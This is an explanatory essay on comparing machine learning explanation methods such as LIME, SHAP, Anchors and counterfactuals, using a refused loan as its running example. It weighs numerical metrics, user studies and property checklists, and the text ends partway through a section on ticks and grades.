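# Comparing explanation methods for machine learning: numerical measurement and qualitative property checklists

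## What explanation methods produce and what it means to compare them

A machine learning model derives its rules from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Banks use such models to score loan applicants and hospitals use them to flag disease, but the models that predict best are often impossible to follow by reading them. An explanation method produces an account of why a model gave an output, or of how the model behaves in general. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) counted 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Anyone who needs an explanation has to choose among these methods, and researchers disagree about how to compare them. Some calculate scores, some run tests on people, and some hold that qualities such as intuitiveness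 cannot be scored and instead print a table of which method has which quality.

### One refusal, three explanations

Suppose someone applies to a bank for an $8,000 loan. The applicant earns $38,000 a year, has a credit score of 640 and has held the same job for six years. The bank's model rates the application 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. The bank lends only at 0.50 or above, so it refuses the loan, and the applicant asks why.

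One possible answer is a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. The average application scores 0.60. This applicant's credit score lowered that by 0.15 and the income lowered it by 0.09, while the steady job added 0.04 and the modest size of the loan added 0.02, for a total of 0.42. The applicant knows that the credit score lowered the total most, but not what credit score would have been good enough. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019) point out in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* that changing the most important feature may not flip the decision, and that nobody may be able to change that feature.

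The bank could instead give an if-then rule: if the credit score is 649 or below and income is under $45,000, the model refuses the application. Anyone who meets both conditions can expect the same result, whatever their job history. The rule doesn't show which condition weighed more.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. Here, one might be that the applicant would have got the loan with an income of $48,000. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) treats "why was the loan denied?" and "what can she do differently?" as separate questions, and only the counterfactual answers the second directly. That answer holds as long as the bank keeps the same model. The counterfactual also omits the credit score, which the attribution ranked first.

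All three explanations can be accurate about the same model, but they are different kinds of object: a set of signed numbers, a condition that an applicant either meets or does not, and a description of a hypothetical, slightly richer applicant. Counting their parts (four contributions, two conditions, one change) does not make them comparable, because the parts are not alike. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) raised this difficulty early, in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, when they asked how to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few prototypes (typical examples). A single prototype can carry far more information than a single feature.

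### The methods and how researchers sort them

Five methods, or groups of methods, recur in the literature on comparison.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME makes many altered copies of the input being explained, gets the model's output for each, and fits a weighted sum of features to those outputs. The copies most like the original count most in the fit. The weights in the sum are the explanation, and a cap on the number of features keeps it short enough to read.

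SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed, also produces attributions, but borrows from game theory a formula for dividing a joint payoff among players. It starts from the model's average output, brings in the applicant's features one at a time, records how far each one shifts the expected output, and averages over every order in which the features could have come in. The contributions then add up exactly to the output:

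f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φ_M

where f(x) is the model's output for this applicant, φ₀ is the average output and each other φ is the contribution of one feature. The loan attribution above has this form. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one division has this property while also giving absent features nothing and never cutting a feature's credit when its effect grows. LIME's usual settings do not deliver that division, so LIME and SHAP can print lists that look alike and contain different numbers.

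Anchors, a later method by the inventors of LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), produces rules. A rule qualifies if the model gives the same output for nearly all the altered copies of the input that satisfy it (at least 95% in the paper's examples). The best qualifying rule is the one that applies most widely. The cut-off of 649 in the loan example comes from one of the paper's rules, for a model trained on data from the website Lending Club. A credit score of 649 or below was enough for the model to predict a bad loan.

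Counterfactual generators search for an altered version of an applicant that is close to the original and that the model would accept. Mothilal and colleagues built DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), which returns several counterfactuals at once and balances their closeness to the applicant against their variety. Users can rule out changes that make no sense for them, such as an income above some ceiling. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) recommends DiCE for sensitive fields such as finance and healthcare.

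Saliency maps are for images. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) presented a way to compute, for a given image and class, a map highlighting the areas that mark the image as belonging to that class. This method doesn't apply to a loan application, which contains no image, so some pairs of methods are never alternatives for the same task.

Researchers sort these methods in three ways, one of which is by how much of the model's behaviour they explain. A local explanation accounts for a single output, and a global one accounts for the model's overall behaviour. All three answers to the loan applicant are local, while a ranking of the features that matter most across all the bank's customers would be global. In *Explainability Fact Sheets*, Sokol and Flach (2019) add a middle category, the cohort, for explanations that hold for a subgroup.

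Explanation methods also divide into post-hoc methods, which people apply to a trained model, and built-in explanation, where the model is simple enough to serve as its own explanation. For example, a bank that decided loans with a short decision tree could show a rejected applicant the branch that led to the refusal.

A model-agnostic method uses only a model's inputs and outputs, while a model-specific method relies on the internals of one type of model. LIME and Anchors are model-agnostic. Saliency maps are model-specific because they rely on the internals of a neural network. SHAP has versions of both kinds. DiCE, as first published, falls between the two because its search works only on models whose output changes smoothly with the input.

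These categories overlap, and surveys draw them differently. The textbook chapter *Methods Overview* gives the case of linear regression, the standard example of built-in explanation. Multiplying each coefficient by the feature's value and subtracting the average of that product gives the Shapley values, which SHAP estimates post hoc. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (Belle and Papantonis, 2021) groups LIME with Anchors, as methods that replace a complex model with a simpler one. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) groups LIME with SHAP, as methods that score features. Both groupings are right, since LIME builds a simpler model and reports its feature weights. But readers who rely on different surveys will compare LIME with different methods.

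### Properties, metrics and three levels of evaluation

Researchers can easily compare the accuracy of two predictive models by checking the predictions against what happened. But they have no known correct explanations to check a real model's explanations against. The companion chapter *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* observes that researchers can construct something like a correct explanation only with simulated data. So they instead ask whether an explanation has the qualities that a good explanation should have.

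A property is a quality that an explanation or a method may have, and a metric is a calculation that turns a property into a number. Stability, for instance, is a property. An explanation is stable if it changes little when someone reruns the method or alters the input slightly. If the applicant's income had been $38,100, a stable method would give almost the same account of the refusal. To turn stability into a metric, someone has to decide how much to alter the input and how to measure the distance between two explanations. Rules need a different distance measure than lists of numbers do.

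One property can have several candidate metrics. *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* describes comprehensibility as extremely important but difficult to define, and mentions two ways to measure it: counting the features or rules in the explanation, or testing how well people can predict the model's behaviour after reading it. These two metrics may rank different explanations highest. The chapter also acknowledges that some of the properties it lists have no agreed metric.

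Those two ways of measuring comprehensibility belong to different levels of a scheme by Doshi-Velez and Kim that most later work on evaluation has kept. At the top level, application-grounded evaluation, experts do the real task. In the loan example, credit officers would review actual refusals with an explanation, and the experimenter would record whether they caught more of the model's mistakes. Doshi-Velez and Kim want such trials to use a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by people help other people with the same task.

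Human-grounded evaluation uses lay people instead of experts and gives them a simpler task. Participants might choose the better of two explanations. They might also read an application and an explanation, then predict the model's decision or say what would have to change for the decision to be different. These studies cost less and make it easier to recruit enough participants, but their results may not hold for credit officers.

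Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a computed proxy for explanation quality, such as the depth of a decision tree, and involves no people. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the proxy, but they also allow it when a method is immature or when experiments on people would be unethical.

All three levels can produce numbers, so the dispute over measurement is not simply between human studies and numbers. Doshi-Velez and Kim imagine a large table with real tasks as rows, methods as columns, and each method's measured performance on each task in the cells. Its layout would resemble the tables of ticked properties that other authors publish, but filling each cell would require an experiment.

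### What the numbers allow

Once a comparison has produced numbers or grades, we need to know which arithmetic operations are valid on them. The usual starting point is *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946), which responded to a similar dispute. A British scientific committee had spent seven years debating whether human sensation can be measured, and remained divided. The psychologist S. S. Stevens replied that measurement means assigning numerals to things according to a rule, and that different rules produce different scales, of which he distinguished four.

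| Scale | What the numbers record | Everyday example | Arithmetic it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Same or different | Numbers on football shirts | Counting cases, finding the most common class |
| Ordinal | Order | Finishing places in a race | The above, plus medians and percentiles |
| Interval | Order and equal differences | Temperature in Celsius | The above, plus differences, means and standard deviations |
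| Ratio | Order, equal differences and a true zero | Weight | The above, plus ratios such as "twice as much" |

By his test, a calculation is legitimate if its result still holds after the numbers are changed in a way that preserves the scale's information. Calling 20 °C twice as hot as 10 °C fails this test, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Finishing places don't even support averaging, because an average treats the gaps between places as equal, while second place may be a hair or a full minute behind first.

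Stevens accepted that psychologists routinely average ordinal data, often with fruitful results, and warned only that such averages are wrong to the extent that the gaps between grades are unequal. Some statisticians, including Velleman and Wilkinson in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, reject his classification of measurement scales as a guide to practice, but his warning about unequal gaps does not depend on the rest of the classification.

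A tick for "works with any model" only sorts explanation methods into two classes. A grade of low, medium or high for user-friendliness, meaning how easily the intended users can obtain, read and act on an explanation, also ranks them. The seconds a method takes to run and the number of features it lists are ratio scales, but the property a metric stands for may not follow the same scale. An explanation with four features has twice as many as one with two, but it is not necessarily twice as hard to understand. It may well be easier if its features are income, age, rent and savings and the other's are obscure formulas. The number of features may therefore not even rank explanations correctly by comprehensibility.

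### Three views

Some researchers think assessors should compare explanation methods by recording which properties on a checklist each method has, often in a table of methods against properties. Belle and Papantonis, who call their own evaluation criteria "hard to quantify rigorously", print such tables, and Sokol and Flach want a fact sheet to accompany every method. Others, including Nauta and colleagues, favour automated metrics. They think researchers should calculate a score for each of several properties so that the comparison does not rest on anyone's impression. *EXCODER* (2026), on explaining models that classify time series, adopts their list of properties for this purpose. A third group, including Doshi-Velez and Kim, favours user studies. They argue that explanations are for people, so the strongest evidence for a method is that people do a real task better with it.

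The disagreement rests on a few questions that evidence can address. Automated metrics can replace judgement only if different metrics for the same property give consistent results. User ratings are worth collecting as a measure of understanding if people who call an explanation clear have understood the model better, which is far from obvious. A presence table is unreliable if two assessors working separately would tick different cells. A bank that wants to choose the one best method also has to know whether agreed ticks can be added up.

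## Why intuitiveness, domain-bound explanation and user-friendliness resist measurement

Researchers who call intuitiveness unmeasurable accept that users can rate it, but doubt that the ratings describe the explanation method. If fifty people scored LIME out of ten for intuitiveness, their average score might depend more on who they were and which example they saw than on LIME. The researchers have the same doubt about user-friendliness and about whether an explanation uses the terms of the field it serves.

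Saying that a property "cannot be measured" can mean three things of very different strength. The strongest claim is that no procedure could produce a number with the right meaning, however much time and money researchers had. Only this claim would give a permanent reason to do without numbers. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) offers grounds for it, arguing that the best explanation of a phenomenon depends on who wants it and why. A milder claim is that existing measures are poor or missing. In *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods*, Löfström, Hammar and Johansson (2022) reviewed fifteen surveys and found four user criteria (expectation, curiosity, cognition and context knowledge) with no method of measurement. Bodria, Giannotti and Pedreschi likewise blame a lack of standard metrics. The mildest claim is that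 measurement is impractical. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) calls user studies costly, prone to bias and difficult to scale.

### What a number would have to capture

Intuitiveness is how readily a given person grasps an explanation without instruction. A method is intuitive only in the sense that its explanations usually make sense at first sight to the people who receive them. Measuring intuitiveness would therefore require recording what those people understood and how quickly. It would also require accounting for practice, since a credit officer who has read a thousand SHAP charts may find the next one obvious.

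*Survey of Explainable Machine Learning with Visual and Granular Methods beyond Quasi-explanations* (Kovalerchuk, Ahmad and Teredesai, 2020) reproduces a definition by Muggleton and co-workers that comes close. The comprehensibility of a rule P for a population S, written C(S, P), is the average accuracy with which people from S can use P to classify new cases after studying it briefly and putting it away. T(S, P) is the average time they spend studying it. In the loan example, the bank would show people the if-then rule, take it away, and ask them to sort new applications.

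A domain-bound explanation uses the concepts of the field where people apply the model, not raw inputs or model internals. Kovalerchuk and colleagues want explanations to use these concepts, which make up the domain's ontology. Model weights, distances and hidden layers are not concepts in medicine or lending, and they call an explanation that relies on them a quasi-explanation. They illustrate the danger with a linear model that takes an object's length and its weight in kilograms. Recording the length in metres instead of decimetres makes its coefficient ten times larger, and length overtakes weight as the more "important" input, though the objects are the same.

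SHAP avoids that problem because each of its contributions is a share of the model's output. But the 0.15 that the applicant lost for a low credit score is an amount on the model's own scale, a concept that lending doesn't use. The if-then rule does better because it mentions only credit scores and incomes. Kovalerchuk and colleagues call such a rule explainable. They call it explained only when an expert also accepts it as consistent with what is known in the field, for example because a credit officer can see why the threshold should be 649.

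A measure of how domain-bound an explanation is would have to cover both its vocabulary and its fit with expert knowledge. One could count the terms that appear in a lending glossary, for example, but a domain term isn't always useful, and nobody has settled how many terms from outside the domain an explanation can contain before it stops being useful. The usual alternative is to require that the explanation make sense to a domain expert. Kovalerchuk and colleagues complain that such statements "are not very helpful because they are not operational", meaning that they provide no way to check whether an explanation qualifies. Some fields, such as film rating prediction, also have little theory for an expert to consult, and in others the experts disagree.

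The phrase "domain-specific" also has no standard definition. It can mean that an explanation uses a field's concepts, or that a method works in only one field, which is closer to a criticism than to praise. A method can fit the first meaning but not the second: Kovalerchuk and colleagues describe their own visual methods as domain-agnostic and the resulting explanations as domain-specific. *How to choose an Explainability Method?* (2021) uses "explanation domain" in a third sense, for whether an explanation refers to the original features or to transformed ones. An assessor can determine this from a method's documentation, and can often determine from it whether the method works in only one field. It is harder to judge whether an explanation uses a field's concepts well.

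User-friendliness covers obtaining an explanation, reading it and acting on it. Obtaining one may take a developer an afternoon of programming, which is why *How to choose an Explainability Method?* has entries for code availability and for the inputs a method needs. A loan applicant only needs the bank to send a letter. Reading the letter depends on its length and wording. Acting on it depends on what the applicant can change, which includes the size of the loan but not their age. A single score would have to combine hours of work, misreadings and workable next steps, so whoever designs it would have to decide how many minutes of reading a workable next step is worth.

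### The property belongs to an explanation and its reader together

Suppose the bank says it refused the loan because the applicant's income and character were too low. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, use this pair of reasons as an example: people easily understand "income", but "character" is ambiguous. A credit officer knows "character" as a standard heading in assessing borrowers, but the applicant may take it as an insult. How intuitive the explanation is therefore depends partly on who reads it.

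Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence*, quote Mueller and co-workers, who hold that an explanation arises from the text together with the learner's knowledge, situation and goals, so being an explanation is "not a property of the text". Goals matter even among experts. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* points out that someone who wants to make crude interventions in a model may accept a different level of detail from someone who must guarantee its performance.

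One experiment suggests how much ratings of an explanation depend on the reader. In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict which telecoms customers would leave and which patients smoked. They wrote one set of explanations from models that used the most informative features, and another from models whose features people had also rated as understandable. Fifty-nine participants then scored explanations from both sets on a questionnaire. After the researchers accounted for the type of explanation, differences between participants made up 55.4% of the remaining variance in the telecoms scores and 79.7% in the medical scores. Differences between the predictions being explained made up 6.7% and 0.9%.

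These figures are weaker evidence than they look. They show that some people give everything higher marks, which may be generosity and would not change how the explanations rank. The questionnaire may also have been too insensitive. Its results showed no significant difference between the two sets, but when another 60 participants chose which of two explanations they understood better, they picked the one with understandable features an estimated 64.5% of the time for telecoms and 71.5% for medicine. Asking a better question partly fixed this failure of measurement, although a choice between two explanations gives only their order.

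Better evidence that the ranking itself changes with the reader comes from refused loans. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, studied the usual measure of a counterfactual's quality, its proximity to the real applicant:

proximity = Σ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| / rangeᵢ

where xᵢ is the applicant's value for feature i, x′ᵢ is the value in the counterfactual, and rangeᵢ is the spread of that feature in the data. Lower is better. Suppose our applicant could get the loan either by earning $10,000 more or by raising the credit score by 55 points. If incomes in the data span $100,000 and credit scores span 550 points, each change covers a tenth of its range and the two counterfactuals tie at 0.10.

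Applicants may prefer one counterfactual to another even when a metric scores them equally. Choudhury and colleagues showed 20 crowd-workers 20 refused applications, each with two counterfactuals. The workers chose the one with better proximity in 63.81% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. One participant ranked the credit score as the second easiest of five features to change, while another ranked it the hardest. The researchers therefore built a model that weighted each feature by how hard each person found it to change and included personal limits beyond which a change was unacceptable. In a second study, with 41 participants, this model predicted people's choices with 84.37% accuracy.

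Intuitiveness depends on the reader, as a shoe's fit depends on the foot, but both can be measured. The definition of C(S, P) handles this dependence by naming the population. No single figure can, even in principle, describe LIME's intuitiveness without specifying a reader. A checklist tick for intuitiveness has the same defect, because it sorts methods into classes, which Stevens counted as a form of measurement. Figures for a named group are possible but expensive. Rossberg and colleagues recruited 1,440 people to develop and check their scale on nine features, and a bank that used it would need new ratings from each group it writes to.

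### Outputs of different kinds share no unit

The three accounts of the refused loan differ in kind partly because they answer different questions. *GFGE* (2026), which proposes a common framework for explanation methods, distinguishes questions that ask for a reason, a contrast, a hypothetical outcome, a feasible change or a global pattern. Nobody can tell whether an attribution or a counterfactual is more intuitive without knowing which question the user wants answered. *An Overview of Computational Approaches for Interpretation Analysis* (2018) reports that no general automatic measure exists and that methods are hard to compare directly, partly because their results come in different formats.

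A shared task can supply the missing unit of measurement. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, had 288 people decide whether to accept or reject eight loan requests. Some worked alone, some saw an AI system's prediction, and others saw the prediction with an explanation in the form of similar past cases, feature contributions, a rule or a counterfactual. Although the explanations took different forms, the researchers could count correct decisions under every condition. Counterfactuals improved overall accuracy, while feature contributions did not improve it over the other conditions.

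However, the unit of measurement is specific to the task. These participants took the role of a credit officer deciding which loans to approve. A refused applicant wants to know what to change, and an experiment on that task might rank the same four kinds of explanation differently. C(S, P) suits rules well because they are easy to apply to new applications, whereas an attribution for one applicant gives readers much less to apply to the next.

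Löfström and colleagues propose appropriate trust as the common measure, meaning how well users tell a model's correct predictions from its mistakes and act accordingly. It works for any kind of explanation. They concede that it doesn't directly show how users experience the explanation, so it measures something other than intuitiveness, though a bank may care about it more. They also found no agreed threshold for acceptable trust, so a study could show that one method is better than another without showing that either is good enough.

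The outputs of different explanation methods share no common unit, so it is impossible in principle to calculate from the outputs alone which method is more intuitive. Once someone has chosen a task, the remaining difficulty is practical, because every task needs its own experiment.

### No correct explanation to score against

An explanation may be easy to understand and still leave the reader with a false belief. Rizzo and colleagues separate an explanation into evidence, such as numbers taken from inside the model, and an interpretation that gives the evidence a meaning. The evidence can be accurate while the interpretation is wrong. Their example is attention weights, which many language models use to combine information from different words. Researchers commonly took a large weight to mean that the word was important to the output. This interpretation was plausible, but later work disproved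 it. A survey of intuitiveness taken before that work would have given the mistaken interpretation a high score.

The loan counterfactual carries a similar risk. Even if an income of $48,000 would have secured the loan, the model may behave erratically around that figure and refuse the applicant again at $49,000. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) stresses that the recipient of a counterfactual cannot know whether the bank's model behaves well nearby or whether the explanation is formally correct but misleading. The applicant's rating of the letter therefore can't reveal the problem.

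Researchers can partly get around this problem by asking readers what the bank would decide about an altered application, then running the application through the model to check their answers. This doesn't show whether a reader was right for the right reason. Two people may both predict a refusal, one because of the credit score and the other because of the income. Rizzo and colleagues make the same point about models. A model can tell zebras from salmon by anatomy or by habitat, and its answers may not show which it used.

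*An Overview of Computational Approaches for Interpretation Analysis* mentions that researchers can simplify the task until they can specify the best explanation. A bank could build a toy model that refuses everyone with a credit score under 650 and ignores everything else, then see which explanations lead readers to that rule. The results might not hold for the real model.

Domain-bound explanations can be compared with what experts already believe. In earlier work that Kovalerchuk and colleagues describe, a radiologist wrote classification rules in ordinary terms such as "high" and "large", and the researchers separately derived rules with numerical thresholds from data. The radiologist then compared the two sets and confirmed or rejected the data-based one. The procedure is repeatable, but it tests agreement with an expert, who may be wrong.

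For all three properties, the lack of ground truth mainly supports the complaint that measurement has been poor. It is a more serious problem for faithfulness, which concerns whether an explanation gives the model's real reasons.

### Several qualities under one name

Cau and Spano's participants found counterfactuals less understandable than other explanations, yet counterfactuals raised their accuracy. User-friendliness involves both how easily people understand an explanation and how well they act on it. A single score would either offset one against the other or depend on which one the researcher measured.

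*Post-hoc explanation of black-box classifiers using confident itemsets* (2020) gives each method an "interpretability score" by averaging ratings from 20 researchers and postgraduate students in AI and related fields. They rated explanations from 1 to 5 on how easy they were to understand, how easily they let the reader infer the model's logic, their size, and their relevance to the task. A method rated 5, 5, 1 and 1 would get the same score as one rated 3 on all four, though a bank would have good reason to treat them differently. Ratings from people who work in AI are also poor evidence of how loan applicants would rate the same explanations.

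Understanding even a single input has two parts. When Rossberg and colleagues analysed the answers to their questionnaire, a model with two underlying qualities fitted much better than a model with one, which fitted badly. The first quality is knowing what a feature means and how it is measured, and the second is seeing it as a sensible and fair basis for the prediction. A postcode, which a member of one of their focus groups raised as a problematic input for mortgage decisions, could score high on the first and low on the second. The two qualities were correlated, at 0.48 for numerical features and 0.71 for categorical ones, so people who understand a feature also tend to approve of its use, but not reliably enough for one score to measure both.

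The same pattern appears among methods. *XAI-Arena* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model rated explanations while playing different kinds of reader. No method scored highest on every dimension. When playing an end user, the model gave its lowest marks for simplicity, clarity, interpretability and actionability. Real end users may rate explanations differently, but the recommendation to keep the dimensions separate doesn't depend on the simulated ratings. Sokol and Flach's fact sheets likewise split usability into separate items.

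Bundling is therefore a fault in how researchers have measured, and they can correct it by reporting each part separately. They still cannot measure the total, even in principle, because no observation can settle how much ease of reading is worth relative to ease of acting. That depends on what the bank and its customers want.

### A score for explainability

The most direct attempt to put a number on these qualities happens to concern lending. Islam, Eberle and Ghafoor (2019), in *Towards Quantification of Explainability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, define explainability as the extent to which a recipient can gain a qualitative understanding of how a model's input relates to its prediction, "in a recipient friendly manner". They start from a well-known psychological estimate that people can handle about seven pieces of information at once, give or take two, and they treat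 each feature as one such piece, or cognitive chunk. Their formula is:

E = w₁/Nᵢ + w₂/Nₒ + w₃(1 − I)

Here Nᵢ is the number of input chunks and Nₒ is the number of chunks in the explanation. I is the strength of interaction, meaning how much the features' effects depend on one another, and ranges from 0 to 1. The weights add up to 1 and default to a third each. A model with one input chunk, one chunk in the explanation and no interaction would score 1.

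The formula was tested on models that predict mortgage bankruptcy, using three sets of features. The first had all 30 original features. The second kept only those that matched the "5 C's of credit", a traditional checklist for lenders: character, capital, capacity, collateral and cycle. The third combined the matching features into five new ones, one for each C.

| Features | Input chunks | Output chunks | Interaction | Score |
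|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 | 30 | 0.556 | 0.1701 |
| Matching the 5 C's | 7 | 7 | 0.5233 | 0.2539 |
| One for each C | 7 | 5 | 0.5251 | 0.2723 |

The score rose from 0.17 to 0.2723, which Islam and colleagues report as a 60.14% improvement with a negligible loss of predictive performance. They add that SHAP would leave the original model's score at 0.17 because it doesn't reduce the number of chunks in the output.

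Fewer input chunks added about 0.037 to the score, fewer output chunks about 0.056, and weaker interaction about 0.010, so roughly nine-tenths of the improvement came from shorter lists. Displaying only SHAP's top five contributions would raise its score from 0.17 to about 0.23 with everything else unchanged, although the model would be no simpler and the reader would have less information. The 60% improvement also depends on the equal weights. If only interaction counted, the improvement would be about 7%, and if only the length of the output counted, the score would be six times as high.

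Nothing in the formula refers to lending, so the score would still have been 0.2723 if Islam and colleagues had labelled their five features F1 to F5. The familiar names may even make the features seem easier to understand than they are, because each new feature is a sum of related feature values multiplied by correlation coefficients. A credit officer would recognise the word "capacity" but not the sum behind it, which is close to what Kovalerchuk and colleagues call a quasi-explanation. The formula also counts "character", the term that Rossberg and colleagues chose as their example of ambiguity, as one chunk, the same as it would count "income".

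The formula also leaves out the recipient, who is part of the definition. The same explanation would get the same score for an expert and a first-time applicant, even though Islam and colleagues note that an expert may be able to take in much more detail. Shorter explanations are also not always better. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) presents people with two versions of feedback from a bank. One says that the bank would still have accepted a customer's application if the loan had run for 55 months, and the other adds "because your Amount is $2063". The extra clause should make the explanation worse by chunk count, but people preferred explanations with such a clause.

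The formula measures only compactness, with a small adjustment for interaction. Compactness is useful to know, and anyone can recalculate it without recruiting participants. Islam and colleagues present the score as a proxy and leave human studies to later work. Two years later, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021) still called the quantification of explainability an open challenge. Researchers could begin to fill this gap with a small experiment. They could show one group of credit officers the five-part breakdown under its lending names and another group the same breakdown labelled F1 to F5, then compare how well each group predicts the model's decisions. Any difference would be the effect of the domain terms for those officers on that task.

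## The case for comparing methods by a table of properties

A bank can answer many of its questions about explanation methods without running an experiment. For example, LIME reports weights but doesn't identify a change that would get an applicant the loan, and DiCE, as first published, can't handle a model whose output changes in jumps. Anyone with the papers and the code can check these facts about how the methods work. A presence table collects such facts, with methods along one side, properties along the other, and a tick, word or grade in each cell.

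The best argument for such tables is that some properties have no degrees. A method either works with the bank's model or it doesn't, and the bank would learn nothing from a compatibility score of 0.7. Tables also make it possible to compare attributions, rules and counterfactuals without a common unit, because an assessor can check whether each one shows the applicant what to change. The practice of people who make tables gives little support to the more ambitious argument that nobody can score intuitiveness and user-friendliness, so a tick is the best anyone can do.

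### Feature analysis in software engineering

Software engineers were comparing tools this way by the 1990s. DESMET, a project backed by Britain's Department of Trade and Industry, identified nine ways to evaluate methods and tools for developing software. Kitchenham, Linkman and Law report in *DESMET* (1997) that the project wrote detailed guidelines for three of them: formal experiments, quantitative case studies and feature analysis. In a feature analysis, assessors list the features that users need and judge how well each tool provides them.

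Marshall (2016), in *Tool support for systematic reviews in software engineering*, a doctoral thesis that Kitchenham co-supervised, explains when DESMET recommends each approach. Evaluators should use quantitative methods, such as an experiment, to measure a tool's effect within an organisation. They can use qualitative methods to judge whether a tool suits a particular setting, and Kitchenham considered feature analysis the most likely choice for comparing several tools. Feature analysis also works for new tools that nobody yet knows how to measure. By this guidance, a bank should use feature analysis to find out which explanation methods can suggest a remedy, and a quantitative method to find out whether explanations reduce complaints.

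Marshall also repeats Kitchenham's warnings that the assessments are subjective and that splitting features too finely makes the list take too long to work through and the scores hard to interpret. A screening, the version that takes the least effort, relies mostly on documents and records only whether each feature is present, partly present or absent, so Kitchenham recommended adding assessments based on actual use. A DESMET evaluation is also meant to inform a decision in one context, not to rank tools by effectiveness, although Marshall went on to calculate overall scores.

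The precedent only partly fits explanation methods. Marshall compared four programs that help researchers review literature, and many of the features were functions a program either has or lacks, such as support for several users. The qualities of an explanation depend more on the model, the data and the reader.

*Systematic Evaluation and Usability Analysis of Formal Tools for Railway System Design* (2021), another comparison in the same field, covers programs that engineers use to check railway designs mathematically. Its assessors left out four features: how readable the notation is, how steep the learning curve is, how much computing power the program uses, and how well it copes with large designs. They could not judge these objectively enough without dedicated experiments. Two of the four, readability and learning curve, are closely related to intuitiveness and user-friendliness.

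### Building the table

An assessor builds a presence table in five steps: choosing the methods, choosing the properties, defining each property, finding evidence and filling the cells.

Anyone making a table of methods has to decide how finely to divide them. Belle and Papantonis give SHAP two rows in their table of 13 methods. According to the table, KernelSHAP works with any model but assumes that the inputs are independent of one another. TreeSHAP, which is for models built from decision trees, doesn't make that assumption. A single row for SHAP would have been wrong about one version or vague about both. The difference matters to a bank if customers with high incomes also tend to have good credit scores, because those inputs aren't independent.

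The choice of properties determines which differences a reader can see. Belle and Papantonis's table has eight columns, and Anchors and distillation have identical entries in all of them. For example, both methods simplify the model, work with any model, and accept numbers and categories. But Anchors explains a single decision, while distillation trains a simpler model to imitate the original and tests whether a given set of variables is enough to recreate it. A bank could put an Anchors rule in a letter to an applicant, but it would use distillation to audit its model. The entries may all be correct, but the table has no separate column for whether a method explains one decision or the whole model.

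Assessors can gather properties from the people who will use the table. For the railway comparison, eight participants spent five minutes writing down the features they cared about, without seeing one another's lists, and then discussed them to build a shared list. Assessors can also start from a published list, such as the one in a 2018 book chapter by Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Marko Bohanec, which Sokol and Flach draw on. It separates properties of methods from properties of individual explanations.

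Their list has four properties of methods:

- expressive power, which is the form the explanations can take, such as rules or weights
- translucency, which is how far the method relies on the model's internals
- portability, which is the range of models it works with
- algorithmic complexity, which is how much computation it needs

It has nine properties of individual explanations: accuracy, fidelity (another word for faithfulness), consistency, stability, comprehensibility, certainty, degree of importance, novelty and representativeness.

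A table can record LIME's portability in one entry because it is the same for every applicant. But LIME's faithfulness may be high for one applicant and low for the next, so readers can't tell whether a tick for faithfulness means "always", "usually" or "on average" unless the assessor specifies it.

Authors who choose the properties can favour their own work without intending to. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* includes a table that compares it with four other surveys on four dimensions: the purpose of an explanation method, what it explains, how it presents the explanation and how it derives it. Only the survey's own row has four full ticks, which was predictable because the dimensions come from its own taxonomy. Another survey could have scored best in a table with different dimensions.

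*Uncovering Key Features for Model-Driven Engineering of Complex Performance Indicators* (2025), a paper on software for designing performance measures, calls this problem half of a "two-fold subjectivity". The other half is judging whether a product has a given feature. The paper reduces the first by compiling its list of features before anyone designs a new product to be tested against it. For the second, it recommends clear definitions but leaves it to later work to set unambiguous rules for when a feature counts as covered.

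Marshall's definitions range from checkable to circular. For the feature of supporting the development of a protocol, which is the plan for a literature review, the suggested criteria are a template that several people can work on and automatic tracking of changes. Two assessors could easily check for both. Another feature, simple installation and setup, is met if the evaluator considers the tool simple to install and set up. This restates the feature's name and leaves the decision to the evaluator's taste. Defining an intuitive explanation method as one that users find intuitive would have the same fault.

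Evidence about a method's properties can come from papers and manuals, reading the code, or running the method. *Criteria Based Evaluation Framework for Service Oriented Methodologies* (2020) used DESMET's screening mode, in which a researcher judges methods from the available documents. Documents are the easiest evidence to gather, but they describe how a method's inventors intended it to work.

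### Ticks, categories and grades

Yes-or-no entries suit properties such as whether a method works with any model, though even these properties sometimes need a third option. Belle and Papantonis enter "Not necessarily" for whether LIME produces Shapley values, because it does so only with certain settings.

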